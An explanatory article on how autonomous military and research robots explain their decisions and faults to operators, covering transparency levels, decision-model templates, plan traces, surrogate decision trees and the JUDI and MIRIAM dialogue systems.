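# Robots that explain their actions and faults to military operators

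## What does it mean for a military robot to explain itself?

Armed forces use robots to scout buildings, carry supplies and dispose of explosives, and some of these machines choose their own routes and actions within an assigned task. The operator is the person who assigns the task, supervises the robot and can stop it. A robot explains itself when it informs the operator, on request or unprompted, of what led to its action. The explanation can be a spoken sentence, a line of text or a few icons on a map. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, cites earlier studies in which operators questioned a system's actions because they could not make out its state or its reasons. Most of what researchers know about whether explanations solve this problem comes from simulations and on-screen advice, and very little comes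 from robots in combat.

In one simulation, a soldier and a scout robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, using a detector for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can spot gunmen, and a microphone. At the café it reports, "I have finished surveying the Cafe. I think the place is safe." The soldier can then walk straight in or first put on protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds, plus another 30 to remove it. If the robot wrongly reports that a building is safe and the soldier enters without gear, the soldier dies and the team has to search the whole town again. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested this scenario in an online experiment with 220 people from a crowdwork site.

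Some participants were given a robot whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen. If the robot reports only "safe", the report looks the same whether or not the camera works. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a companion paper (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), gives two longer versions of the report. One adds what each sensor found: no weapons, no gunmen in the camera image, a friendly conversation on the microphone. A soldier who has seen the camera miss a gunman can discount the camera's finding and keep the others. The other version adds a confidence level, such as "78% confident", which drops when the sensors disagree.

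### Which part of the machine holds the answer

Information passes through an autonomous system in a fairly standard order. Sensors produce readings, some of which are wrong. The software uses the readings to compute a belief, the probability it assigns to something it cannot observe directly, such as a 33% chance of toxic chemicals in the farm supply store. The planner compares the available actions by their predicted results and picks one. In the café, it chooses whether to declare the building safe or dangerous by weighing the soldier's health against the time lost using the gear. A controller then turns the choice into movement, speed and steering. Meanwhile, a health monitor watches the battery, motors, radio and sensors.

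An operator's questions can be about different parts of this chain. The answers below are examples for the scout robot, and the last two follow sentence templates by Wang and colleagues.

| Question | Where the answer sits | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | Planner (goal and current step), controller (command now running) | "Surveying the café. The doctor's office is next." |
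| Why? | Belief, plus the goals in the planner | "No sensor found a threat, and gear would slow you down." |
| Why not something else? | Planner, after a comparison with the alternative | "Calling it dangerous would cost you a minute for a very small risk." |
| What happens next? | The planner's predictions | "You have a 33% chance of injury if you enter without gear." |
| Are you working properly? | Health monitor, plus known sensor error rates | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |

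People do not phrase their questions according to which part of the robot is involved, however. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) lists sample questions for a kitchen robot. The answer to "Why didn't you pick the jello box?" is that the box was out of reach. The answer to "Why didn't you pick the peeler?" is that nobody had configured the peeler in the software, and the answer to "Why didn't you give me the lemon?" is that the robot had not seen it. The questions are nearly identical, but the causes have little in common, and the person asking usually does not know which one applies.

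The question "why?" is also ambiguous because the questioner often has another action in mind and wants to know why the machine did not take it. *Explainable Planning* (2017) points out that "because it got me closer to the goal" is no answer to "why did you do that?" A contrastive explanation addresses this by comparing the chosen action with a named alternative. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls this alternative a "foil" and says the questioner should be able to verify either that the planner would not have produced the foil from the same problem, or that the foil is no better than the chosen plan on cost, preference or another relevant measure.

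Contrastive questions, such as "Why did you do this instead of that?", take more work for a robot to answer. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) matches "what?" to the robot's goal, "how?" to its plan and "why?" to its current knowledge of the context, all of which the robot already has when the question is asked. To answer a contrastive question, the robot must go back over its plan and use a model to work out what would have happened otherwise.

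Studies conflict on how often people ask contrastive why-questions. In the user study in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), 151 of 168 questions about computer-generated plans were of this kind. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who watched videos or read reports of household robots at work. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned details of the task. Participants rated questions about how the robot would cope with difficult situations and how it made sure its actions were correct as most important, and why-questions as second least important. The setting probably explains much of the difference, since a person looking at a finished plan has little to ask except why it looks that way, whereas a person watching a robot at work may also worry about mistakes,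 such as dropping something. An operator with a vehicle on patrol may have both kinds of question, but neither study covered patrols.

### Where the software builds the explanation

The answer to an operator's question may lie in any part of the robot, so the component that writes explanations (the explainer) needs access to all of them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that sends every sensor reading and every decision through one central module, which holds both the decision-maker and the explainer. In its worked example, a rover in a nuclear waste store sets off for Waypoint B, detects an obstacle and diverts to Waypoint C. When asked why it went to C instead of B, the rover can reply that its sensors show an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. It can give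 this answer because the reading, the resulting belief and the change of plan all went through the central module. The paper presents only a design, but the explainer in any machine can use only the information that reaches it.

For a military vehicle, that principle makes it matter where the explainer runs. It can run on board or at the operator's station on the ground, and the radio link between them may be slow or jammed by an enemy. An explainer on the ground has only what the vehicle transmitted. If the scout sent "safe, 78%" but kept the microphone recording, no software on the ground can recover what the microphone heard. The software can still produce a fluent guess, and Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without the robot's logs may invent its answers. An on-board explainer can read the full record and summarize the relevant part in a sentence short enough for a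 poor link. If the link is jammed, the operator has to wait for that sentence unless robot and soldier are side by side, as they are at the café.

Ground software can at least make clear that information is missing. Chen and colleagues describe a display for lost communications that marks where contact broke off with a red X and uses dashed lines to show where the vehicle was heading and the route it had been told to take if contact was lost. Because all of this comes from orders given in advance, the display shows what the vehicle should be doing, and the operator has to wait until the link returns to learn what it did.

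The value of a late explanation depends on the operator's role in the decision. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts, so an explanation can inform that decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene, so an explanation is useful for control only if it arrives in time to stop the action. With the human off the loop, nobody can intervene once the system has started, so explanations can only help people decide whether to launch it or examine what it did. Jamming that cuts contact with a vehicle can therefore move its operator from on the loop to off it mid-mission, unless the vehicle has orders to stop or turn back when it loses contact. Whether the lawful use of a weapon requires any of these explanations is disputed.

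### What the operator is supposed to gain

The usual aim is situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) takes the term from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. Outside the café, the soldier perceives that the robot has halted at the door, comprehends that it halted because its microphone picked up hostile voices, and projects that a verdict of "dangerous" will come in the next few seconds.

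Awareness should in turn lead to calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues call accepting bad advice misuse and rejecting good advice disuse. At the café, a soldier who wrongly doubts "safe" loses about a minute, while one who wrongly accepts it dies. Chen and colleagues also insist that better information need not raise trust. If the robot is unreliable, a good display should make its operator trust it less.

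Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad guidance from the machine. If the scout sent only warnings, a soldier who walked in without gear because no warning had come would make an error of omission. A soldier who heard shouting behind the door and still acted on the word "safe" would make an error of commission. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that such errors were more frequent with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. This is a problem for designers, because operators have little reason to keep checking a robot that is almost always right.

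Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. The same display must therefore give the operator grounds to doubt the machine when it is wrong, to counter automation bias, and grounds to accept its advice when it is right, to counter algorithm aversion.

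### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is the extent to which a system shows its goals, reasoning and expected outcomes, in words or on a display. Much of the military research uses the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which describes what the machine has to show. Chen and colleagues derived it partly from Endsley's three levels, which describe what a person knows. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) applies the model to, among other things, RoboLeader, a simulated software agent that recommends route changes for a convoy.

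- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Sample message: "Recommend change of route."
- Level 2 adds the reasoning and the constraints behind the proposal. RoboLeader's message at this level gave the reason "Dense Fog ahead".
- Level 3 adds projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty. A message might read: "New route adds 20 minutes. Arrival before dark likely."

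An explanation need not include every level. In Endsley's scheme each level builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate aspects and suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. Extra detail within a level does not always make it clearer, either. One version of the RoboLeader message read "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The "1 hour" was the age of the report, though a driver could easily take it for the distance to the fog, and participants did worse with this message than with one that gave only the reason.

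Pictures can convey the same content. Boyce and colleagues tested a display for a simulated ground robot that travels with an infantry squad. Four icons for perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication turned green, yellow or red. They gave Level 1 information and roughly indicated whether the robot was working properly. Coloured zones on the map added Level 2 information; a red communications zone meant that jamming devices were in the area. For Level 3, a second row of icons showed the robot's expected condition at the end of the route, and faded zones marked uncertain information.

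Stated confidence does not fit neatly into this scheme. It resembles a Level 3 projection, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a study of advice on choosing between uninhabited vehicles, treats it separately. In that study, the more transparent display showed which environmental factors the software had considered and how each would affect the two vehicles, while the confidence label read only "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The label suggests how carefully to check the advice, but the operator needs the list of factors to notice, for example, that a rainstorm the software counted has already passed.

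### During the mission and afterwards

All of this concerns an operator who has to act within seconds or minutes. Engineers and investigators question the same machine with more time and for other purposes. Marfil and colleagues note that robots' explanations of their own plans are usually used for debugging or assigning liability. The US Defense Department's guidebook on testing autonomous systems (DoD, 2025) lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its test methods, which broadly means recording what happens inside the decision software during a trial. A tester wants time-stamped records of the raw readings, the software's belief at each moment and the plans it discarded, which would be far too much for an operator under fire to take in.

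Luckcuck and colleagues vary the explanation with the asker's role and the time available, giving shorter answers in an emergency. They doubt that explanations built on software developers' debugging tools will suit anyone else. In their waste store, a safety inspector can also ask in advance "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", and the rover does a dry run of the order and reports that the point is too close to a storage drum.

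If the vehicle comes back, one complete log could in principle serve everybody, with the operator getting a sentence drawn from it and the investigator getting all of it. A munition that destroys itself on impact also destroys its log, so the investigator has only what it sent by radio before then. Any extra data sent for the record competes with the operator's messages for bandwidth on that link.

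## How does a robot turn its own reasoning into an explanation?

To answer an operator's question, explanation software has to find the relevant entries in the robot's log of onboard events and put them into words. How well it can do this depends on how the robot makes its decisions. Some robots compute with named quantities, such as the chance of a gunman in the café, which the explanation software can report. Others follow written rules, so the software can trace which rule applied and what triggered it. Engineers who cannot see inside the decision software can only record its behaviour and fit a simpler model that imitates it.

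### Reading the answer out of a decision model

The scout robot at the café runs on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when some of the facts that matter are hidden. Wang and colleagues write the model as a list of six parts, ⟨S, A, P, Ω, O, R⟩:

- **S, the states:** facts about the world, some of them hidden from the robot. They include where the robot and the soldier are, whether a building holds gunmen or chemicals, the soldier's health and the time spent so far.
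- **A, the actions:** moving to a new place, or declaring a building safe or dangerous.
- **P, the transition probabilities:** how likely each action is to lead to each new state. Declaring a dangerous building safe will probably harm the soldier, but not certainly, because the soldier may ignore the advice.
- **Ω, the observations:** the readings the sensors can return.
- **O, the observation probabilities:** how likely each reading is, given what is really in the building.
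- **R, the reward:** a score for each state, which rises with the buildings searched and the soldier's health and falls as time passes.

The robot chooses a declaration by simulating the outcomes of each, weighting them by how likely it believes they are, and picking the declaration with the higher total reward. Declaring "dangerous" amounts to advice to put on protective gear.

For each of the six parts, Wang and colleagues wrote a template, a sentence with a gap in it. To produce an explanation, the software fills the gap with the relevant value from the model. It does no further reasoning, so any probability in the sentence is the one used in the decision. The templates work for any POMDP, but someone has to write phrases for the actions, readings and goals of each new task. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts this among only four works that explain an action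 by both what led to it and its expected results.

### A worked example

The following illustrative calculation uses time penalties from a later version of the same simulation, described in *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018). In that version, the team lost 180 seconds for an injury and 20 seconds each for putting gear on and taking it off. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that a gunman always injures an unprotected soldier and never a protected one.

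Before scanning the café, the robot puts the chance of a gunman inside at 30%. Its camera misses 30% of gunmen and raises a false alarm in 10% of buildings that have none. This time it reports nothing. Out of 1,000 such cafés, 300 would hold a gunman, and the camera would miss 90 of them. The other 700 would be empty, and the camera would correctly stay silent at 630. So the camera is silent at 720 cafés, and 90 of those hold a gunman:

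P(gunman | no report) = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.125

At a 12.5% chance of a gunman, going in without gear adds 0.125 × 180 = 22.5 seconds on average, while putting on the gear always adds 40, so the robot declares the café safe. The two delays are equal when the chance is 40/180, or about 22%, and above that the robot would advise gear. Wearing gear in every building is not an option, because the 2018 mission has 15 buildings and a ten-minute limit, and 15 gear changes at 40 seconds each would use all of it.

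Suppose the soldier has heard from another patrol that gunmen moved into this street overnight, so the robot should have started with a 60% chance that gunmen were present. If the camera again detects nothing, the chance falls only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.36), or 33%. The average time penalty for entering without gear rises to 60 seconds, so the robot should advise the soldier to put the gear on. But the robot doesn't have the patrol's report, so it still advises entering without gear. The table shows sentences the robot could offer, modelled on the templates, and what each would have been with the correct starting figure.

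| Part of the model | Sentence in the example | With the starting chance at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Action: the decision | "I think the café is safe." | "I think the café is dangerous." |
| State: confidence | "I am 88% confident about this assessment." | Belief that the café is safe: 67% |
| Transition: likely outcome | "There is a 12.5% probability that you will be injured if you enter without gear." | 33% |
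| Observation: sensor reading | "My camera has not detected any armed gunmen." | The same |
| Observation probability: sensor reliability | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | The same |
| Reward | "You should be fine without gear. It would slow you down a little." | "It will be dangerous without gear. It would slow you down a little." |

The two sentences about the camera are the same whatever the robot assumed beforehand, so they cannot show the soldier that the robot lacked the news. Only the confidence and outcome sentences contain a number that depends on the starting figure, and the soldier still has to recognise that 88% is too high. With these error rates, a silent camera should divide the odds of a gunman by three, from 3:2 to 1:2 given what the soldier knows, but a soldier at the door of a café is unlikely to work that out.

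A small change to the confidence template would help more. The gap in the template can hold any fact in the model, so the software could fill it with the robot's belief from before the scan: "Before I scanned the café, I put the chance of a gunman at 30%." A soldier who had heard the patrol's report could object at once. The robot would only need to save its earlier belief instead of overwriting it. Marfil and colleagues point out that when a planner explains its decisions in terms of its own internal model, the explanation is valid only for a listener who knows that model intimately.

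The word "dangerous" is also ambiguous in this example. With the starting chance at 60%, the robot would call the café dangerous even though it was 67% sure that nobody was inside, because a one-in-three chance of injury still justifies a 40-second precaution. A soldier who took the word as a description of what is in the building would misunderstand it. The robot's decision depends on the 22% threshold, which none of the six sentences mentions.

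The threshold depends on how heavily the reward weighs an injury, which commanders and programmers must choose because sensor data can't determine it. If the model counted an injury as 600 lost seconds instead of 180, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the robot would advise gear on the original figures. The reward template doesn't show this choice. The software computes the expected reward for each goal separately but selects a phrase based only on whether the result is positive or negative, so the robot would say "slow you down a little" under either weighting.

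A faithful explanation can also rest on a wrong model. If the camera breaks and reports nothing at every building, the lack of a report is no evidence, and the chance of a gunman stays at 30%. Entering without gear then loses 54 seconds on average, so the soldier should wear it. The robot does not detect the fault, so it still calculates 12.5% and reports that its image processing misses 30% of gunmen. Both sentences correctly state the values behind its advice. Wang and colleagues note that the confidence level helped participants decide when to wear gear but does not show that the camera needs repair. They also acknowledge that they use probability to approximate confidence, although the two are generally different concepts.

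### Retracing the steps of a rule-following agent

The rover in the nuclear waste store, which went to Waypoint C instead of B, does not use such probabilities. Luckcuck and colleagues design it around a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that chooses among prepared plans using explicit beliefs and goals. A belief is a statement that the program treats as true, such as "there is an obstacle between A and B". Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold and a series of steps. For example, when an obstacle appears on the route, a plan might send the rover to another waypoint if that waypoint is free.

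For a way to extract explanations, Luckcuck and colleagues point to Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, who adapted a debugging tool for programmers so that it could answer the people who use a robot. The agent keeps a trace, a list in time order of events such as a new belief, the choice of a plan or the execution of an action. Because the trace records changes and not the whole state of the program at every step, it takes little computing effort, and software can still reconstruct that state at any moment. To answer a question, the software starts from the action and works backwards. For the rover, the chain would run like this:

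1. The rover drove to Waypoint C because the agent had selected a plan that contained that step.
2. The agent selected the plan because its condition held and because a new belief had triggered it: there was an obstacle on the way to B.
3. The agent acquired that belief because a sensor reported an obstacle.

By default, the answer goes back only as far as the reason for choosing the plan, and the user can click on a part of it to go further back. A robot often has several tasks running at once, so the trace numbers each task. This lets the search skip unrelated entries, such as a radiation reading the rover took between spotting the obstacle and turning. A dictionary written for each application then turns program code into English. Koeman and colleagues tried this on software that guides an uncrewed aircraft between the legs of an oil rig and chooses its route based on wind speed, wind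 direction and tolerance for risk. The software's developers confirmed that the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but the researchers had not yet formally tested them.

The trace goes back only as far as the sensor report, so it can show that the rover turned because an obstacle was reported, but not whether the obstacle was there. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest attaching a picture of the supposed obstacle so that the operator can check. They also limit machine learning to narrow tasks such as recognising objects in images. This keeps the main decisions traceable but leaves the recognition unexplained, so if a neural network mistakes a shadow for a crate, the trace will repeat the mistake.

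The explanations also leave out why the robot chose one suitable plan over another. In the agent language Koeman and colleagues used, an agent with several suitable plans takes, by default, the one that comes first in the program. Suppose the rover could equally well have gone to Waypoint D, but the programmer wrote the plan for C first. "I went to C because there was an obstacle on the way to B" would be true, but it would omit that the rover chose C over D because of the order of the plans in the program. The trace lists the suitable plans, but the rules that build the explanation use only the chosen plan's trigger and condition.

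The 2019 prototype did not handle questions about why the robot had *not* done something. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a method for answering "why did you do X instead of F?" The method uses a tree of the agent's goals, in which each branch is a way of achieving the goal above it. A full explanation of an action includes the goals above it, the conditions that made it possible, the conditions that ruled out other branches, and the agent's preferences among the branches that remained open. The contrastive answer keeps only the parts that distinguish X from F. It leaves out the reasons that apply above the lowest point in the tree from which the agent could have done either. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that a person who asks about X found nothing odd in what came before.

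Winikoff illustrates this with an agent that wants coffee and begins by fetching its own staff card, which it needs for the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that its colleague Ann is not in her office, where there is a better machine, and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If asked the contrastive question of why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing someone else's, the agent can answer with only two parts, that it has a card and that it prefers using its own. Winikoff also generated 1,000 random goal trees and found that contrastive explanations hardly grew once the full explanations passed about ten parts. That makes them useful when the radio link is poor or the operator is under fire.

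A short, contrastive explanation says why the robot chose one action over another, so it can leave out what the user wants to know if the robot guesses the wrong alternative. Winikoff gave 104 people descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive ones or none. In one scene the robot turned a pancake, and the contrastive explanation compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake in the air. It therefore left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants preferred the full explanation, and they may never have thought of tossing the pancake. Winikoff recommends that users name the alternative themselves.

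Participants trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Neither kind raised trust significantly above the level of people given no explanation. In two of the six scenes, people given full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people given none. The systems were trustworthy, so the lower confidence was unwarranted, and Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations caused it.

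An operator who has to ask for every explanation may not know when to ask. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) proposes that the robot explain itself when it is about to do something surprising. In the paper's example, a kitchen robot told to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher goes to the dishwasher first, because it cannot open the door with its hands full. For each action, the robot stores a list of the actions a user would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, it explains itself and adds the action to the list to avoid repeating the explanation. Each user can have a separate list, which would matter when one operator takes over a vehicle from another mid-mission.

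In a survey on what the robot should tell people, 33 students and academics read about the kitchen robot and rated possible explanations from 1 to 5. Naming only the action or the overall goal scored about 1.5. Listing all the robot's current beliefs scored 3.9, and giving only the facts that decided its choice scored 4.4. A robot can find those facts in the conditions of its current plan and of the larger plans above it. These ratings come from people reading at leisure about household chores. The list of expected actions is also a rough guide to what will surprise an operator, because a normal sequence of actions can still surprise someone who knows about a minefield that the robot doesn't know about.

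### Imitating a controller from outside

Both approaches need access to the decision software. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* describes an earlier project that shows the simplest use of this access. Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues took the plan of an underwater inspection vehicle, a timetable in code, and turned each line into a sentence such as "auv has started moving from wp0 to wp10". An operator can learn from these sentences what the vehicle is doing, but not why the planner put the steps in that order.

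Members of the same group later looked for a method that would work on any vehicle without detailed knowledge of its software, and that they could update whenever the manufacturer changed it. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, outlined the approach, with part of the money coming from the US Office of Naval Research. It relies on a surrogate model, a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complicated system from its inputs. Their surrogate is a decision tree, a series of questions about the vehicle's state that ends in a behaviour. The explainer works in four steps:

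1. Software listens to the messages passing between the vehicle's components and records the vehicle's state along with the behaviour it is carrying out.
2. A learning algorithm fits a decision tree to these records.
3. During a mission, the explainer runs the current state through the tree and notes which answers led to the result. It stores this as a behaviour, a cause and a time, for instance "obstacle avoidance, obstacle found" with a timestamp.
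4. Language software turns the stored entry into a sentence.

The full study, *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023), applied this to uncrewed surface vessels running software from the company SeeByte. Ten simulated missions produced 5,056 records, each containing five facts: whether a plan was ready, the current objective, the type of progress, whether the objective had stayed the same, and whether the vessel had found an obstacle. The tree used these facts to predict which of six behaviours the vessel was carrying out, such as surveying, travelling to a new area or avoiding an obstacle. It was right about 90% of the time. A neural network did no better, so the researchers kept the tree because people can read it.

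They then tested it on two real vessels on the Charles River in Boston, one carrying out the mission while the other looked for obstacles. The tree was right on 99% of 1,331 records. However, the river trial was easier because it left out one of the six behaviours, holding position, and used only a subset of the simulated objectives, according to their project summary, *Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain*.

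The 99% may also overstate how reliable the explanations are when operators need them. The records are snapshots, and a vessel spends most of its time in the middle of a behaviour, when nobody needs to ask about it. All the errors on the river were confusions between surveying and travelling, which the researchers attribute to missing information about the switch between the two. If the errors cluster around such switches, the explainer is least reliable when the vessel changes course, which is when operators are most likely to ask.

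In one simulated mission, the explainer got a switch wrong. The vessel had begun its survey, but the recorded type of progress did not reflect this, so the tree predicted a different behaviour and produced a false explanation. Where the vessel broadcasts its actual behaviour, as it must for the training records, software could catch some of these errors by comparing that behaviour with the tree's prediction and withholding the explanation if they differ.

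That check can't catch a tree that predicts the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Battery level is not among the five facts, so a tree built on them can never give a low battery as a cause. Suppose a vessel cut a survey short to save power, and its current objective changed at the same moment. The tree might correctly predict that the vessel was now travelling and report the new objective as the reason. The operator would hear a plausible explanation that left out the low battery. The 2022 outline listed battery among the states to record, and adding it to the study's five facts would fix this case. But only someone who knows what the controller uses can tell whether the list is complete.

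An operator could receive different explanations of the same prediction by the tree, depending on which technique the designers had picked. Gavriilidis and colleagues also computed Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. When the vessel was surveying, the type of progress alone was enough for the tree to recognise this, while the Shapley values also gave credit to the current objective and to whether that objective had changed. The researchers find both accounts reasonable, but both explain the tree, not the vessel's controller.

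The tree is also weaker on "what if" questions because it only imitates the controller. The explainer can change one fact, such as whether there is an obstacle, and see which behaviour the tree predicts. That prediction is only as reliable as the tree's match to the controller in that situation, which may never have come up in training. The rover, by contrast, uses its actual decision software for a dry run of an order, and a robot with a POMDP can rerun its own calculation with a different starting probability.

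Newer work still relies on imitation but uses a language model to write the explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) extracts a decision path using only observed states and actions, then has a language model describe it. This produced less invented content than giving the model the observations in other forms. The earlier source of error remains, because the explanation will be wrong if the decision path is wrong.

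Engineers with a simulator can test a surrogate's reasons directly. "It turned because it found an obstacle" implies that the vessel would have kept its course without the obstacle, so they can rerun the mission with only the obstacle removed and see whether the real controller still turns the vessel. Gavriilidis and colleagues report a different measure, how often the tree named the right behaviour, and left a formal evaluation of the explanations with users for later.

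## How does an operator question a robot in the field?

Suppose the scout robot is checking a street while its operator waits under cover, and the map shows that it passed a building without scanning it. The operator presses the talk button on a headset and asks, "Why did you skip that building?" The robot's log may hold the reason, but software first has to work out what the operator is asking. Two systems show how software can do this. The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Southern California built the Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface (JUDI) for ground robots. Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and the company SeeByte built MIRIAM for underwater vehicles.

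### From a spoken question to an answer

Speech recognition software first turns the operator's speech into text. Lukin, Bonial and colleagues (2024) report in *SCOUT*, a collection of dialogues from the Army project, that one recogniser transcribed "turn right 45 degrees" as "turn right for you to grieve". Mistakes like this are fairly safe because the result is nonsense. Transcribing "fifteen feet" as "fifty feet" is more dangerous because the robot can carry out either order.

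The software then works out the speaker's intent. People can word one request in many ways, so the Army researchers tried a notation that represents "a left turn", "turn to the left" and "make a left turn" identically. The standard notation did not record whether the speaker was giving an order or asking a question, or whether the action was past or future, so the researchers added both (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2023, *Bot Language (Summary Technical Report, Oct 2016–Sep 2021)*). Without these additions, software could mistake "Why did you skip that building?", a question about a past choice, for an order.

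Next, the software has to tie "that building" to an object on the robot's map, a step called grounding. In one of the Army's dialogues, the operator told a robot to go through "the doorway", turn around and take a picture. The robot replied, "I see more than one doorway. The one to my left?" The operator confirmed this, which tied the phrase to the doorway between the foyer and the kitchen on the map. The clarifying question came 24 seconds after the operator began speaking, and the whole task took 81 seconds. A person was choosing the robot's replies, so software might have been faster.

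In the street example, the question can only refer to a building that the robot skipped. If the robot skipped only one, it does not need to ask which building the operator means. If it skipped two, it can ask, "The doctor's office or the farm supply store?" Earlier turns of the conversation can also clarify a question. After "What is the battery level of vehicle0?", MIRIAM can interpret "What about vehicle1?" as another question about the battery.

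Once the software has identified the building, it searches the log for the decision and finds, for example, that rubble was blocking the way. It then puts the reason into words, often by filling in a template. "I skipped the doctor's office because rubble was blocking the way" is a better answer than "Rubble was blocking the way", because naming the building lets the operator notice if the software picked the wrong one and explained a different decision.

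### How people playing a robot trained JUDI

A dialogue system like JUDI learns from examples of people talking to robots, but such examples are scarce until a robot can hold a conversation. The Army researchers therefore had people play the robot. In their experiments, a participant called the Commander directed a robot through a house-like building to count doorways, shovels or shoes, or to judge whether anyone had been there recently. The Commander had a live map, text messages and still pictures on request, but no video, as might happen on a poor military radio link.

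One experimenter read or listened to the conversation and chose the robot's replies while another drove the robot with a joystick. The researchers split the work because volunteers who had to do both jobs in an earlier pilot study found it extremely hard to switch between them. They did not tell participants that people were controlling the robot. Over four experiments, they then automated the job of the experimenter who chose the replies.

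| Experiment | Who chose the replies | Robot and building | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person typing freely | Real | 10 |
| 2 | A person clicking buttons for common replies | Real | 10 |
| 3 | A person clicking buttons for common replies | Simulated | 63 |
| 4 | Software | Simulated | 10 |

Typing replies was slow, and experimenters worded similar replies differently, which made the data less useful for training. Replacing typing with buttons fixed both problems, and moving to a simulation let the researchers test 63 people in three months. By the end, they had 278 dialogues of about 20 minutes each.

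The software that took over is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories it has learned from examples. In this case, each category is a stored reply. Gervits, Leuski and colleagues, in *A Classification-Based Approach to Automating Human-Robot Dialogue*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers pair each instruction in the recorded dialogues with the experimenter's reply to it. A reply can be a message to the Commander or a simplified order to whoever is driving.
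2. For a new instruction, the classifier estimates which words a suitable reply would contain, based on these pairs.
3. It ranks the stored replies by how well they fit that estimate and picks the best one that scores above a set threshold.
4. If none does, it asks the Commander to rephrase.

The classifier also learned from the experimenters' replies when to ask for clarification. For example, it responds to "Move forward" by asking how far. If two replies tie for the top score, it picks one at random, but asking the Commander would be safer when the two replies would send the robot to different places.

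Gervits and colleagues trained versions of the classifier on dialogues from the first two experiments and tested them on 183 instructions and replies from the third. The best version, trained on 966 utterances, chose the same reply as the human experimenter 75% of the time, and the worst 61%. Lukin and colleagues add that more than half of the mismatched replies would still have moved the conversation forward, because they had the same effect or differed only slightly, for instance in how far the robot should move. However, even a small error in distance could be fatal near a mine.

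In the fourth experiment, participants completed their tasks with the automated system and recovered from its mistakes, for example by cancelling an order, but a person still drove the simulated robot. Alongside the experiments, the researchers built prototypes that also automated the driving, again in simulation. The U.S. Army's *Army research enables conversational AI between Soldiers, robots* (2020) announced a test of JUDI on physical robots for that September, and in 2023 Marge and colleagues wrote that experiments with fielding it were still under way.

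JUDI's main achievement is taking orders. The Army funded the project under a heading that included "Explanation", but the replies that Marge and colleagues describe are status updates, such as "done, sent", and requests for clarification. JUDI is limited to these because Commanders in the training data spent their time giving orders, and the classifier can choose only from stored replies. Matthew Marge, who led the research, told FedScoop in *The Army wants soldiers to talk with robots*, "We want to just prove that robots can interpret language". To answer "Why did you skip that building?", JUDI would also need software that searches the robot's log for reasons.

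### How MIRIAM answers "why?"

MIRIAM gives operators reasons through a chat window added to SeeTrack, SeeByte's commercial map display for underwater vehicles. The British defence ministry's research laboratory partly funded it. During a mission, MIRIAM repeatedly collects data from the software that controls the vehicles and stores them in a database at the operator's station. Hand-written rules interpret the operator's question, and templates turn database search results into a sentence. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues chose templates because customers such as the military prefer wording that does not vary (*Explainable Autonomy*, 2018).

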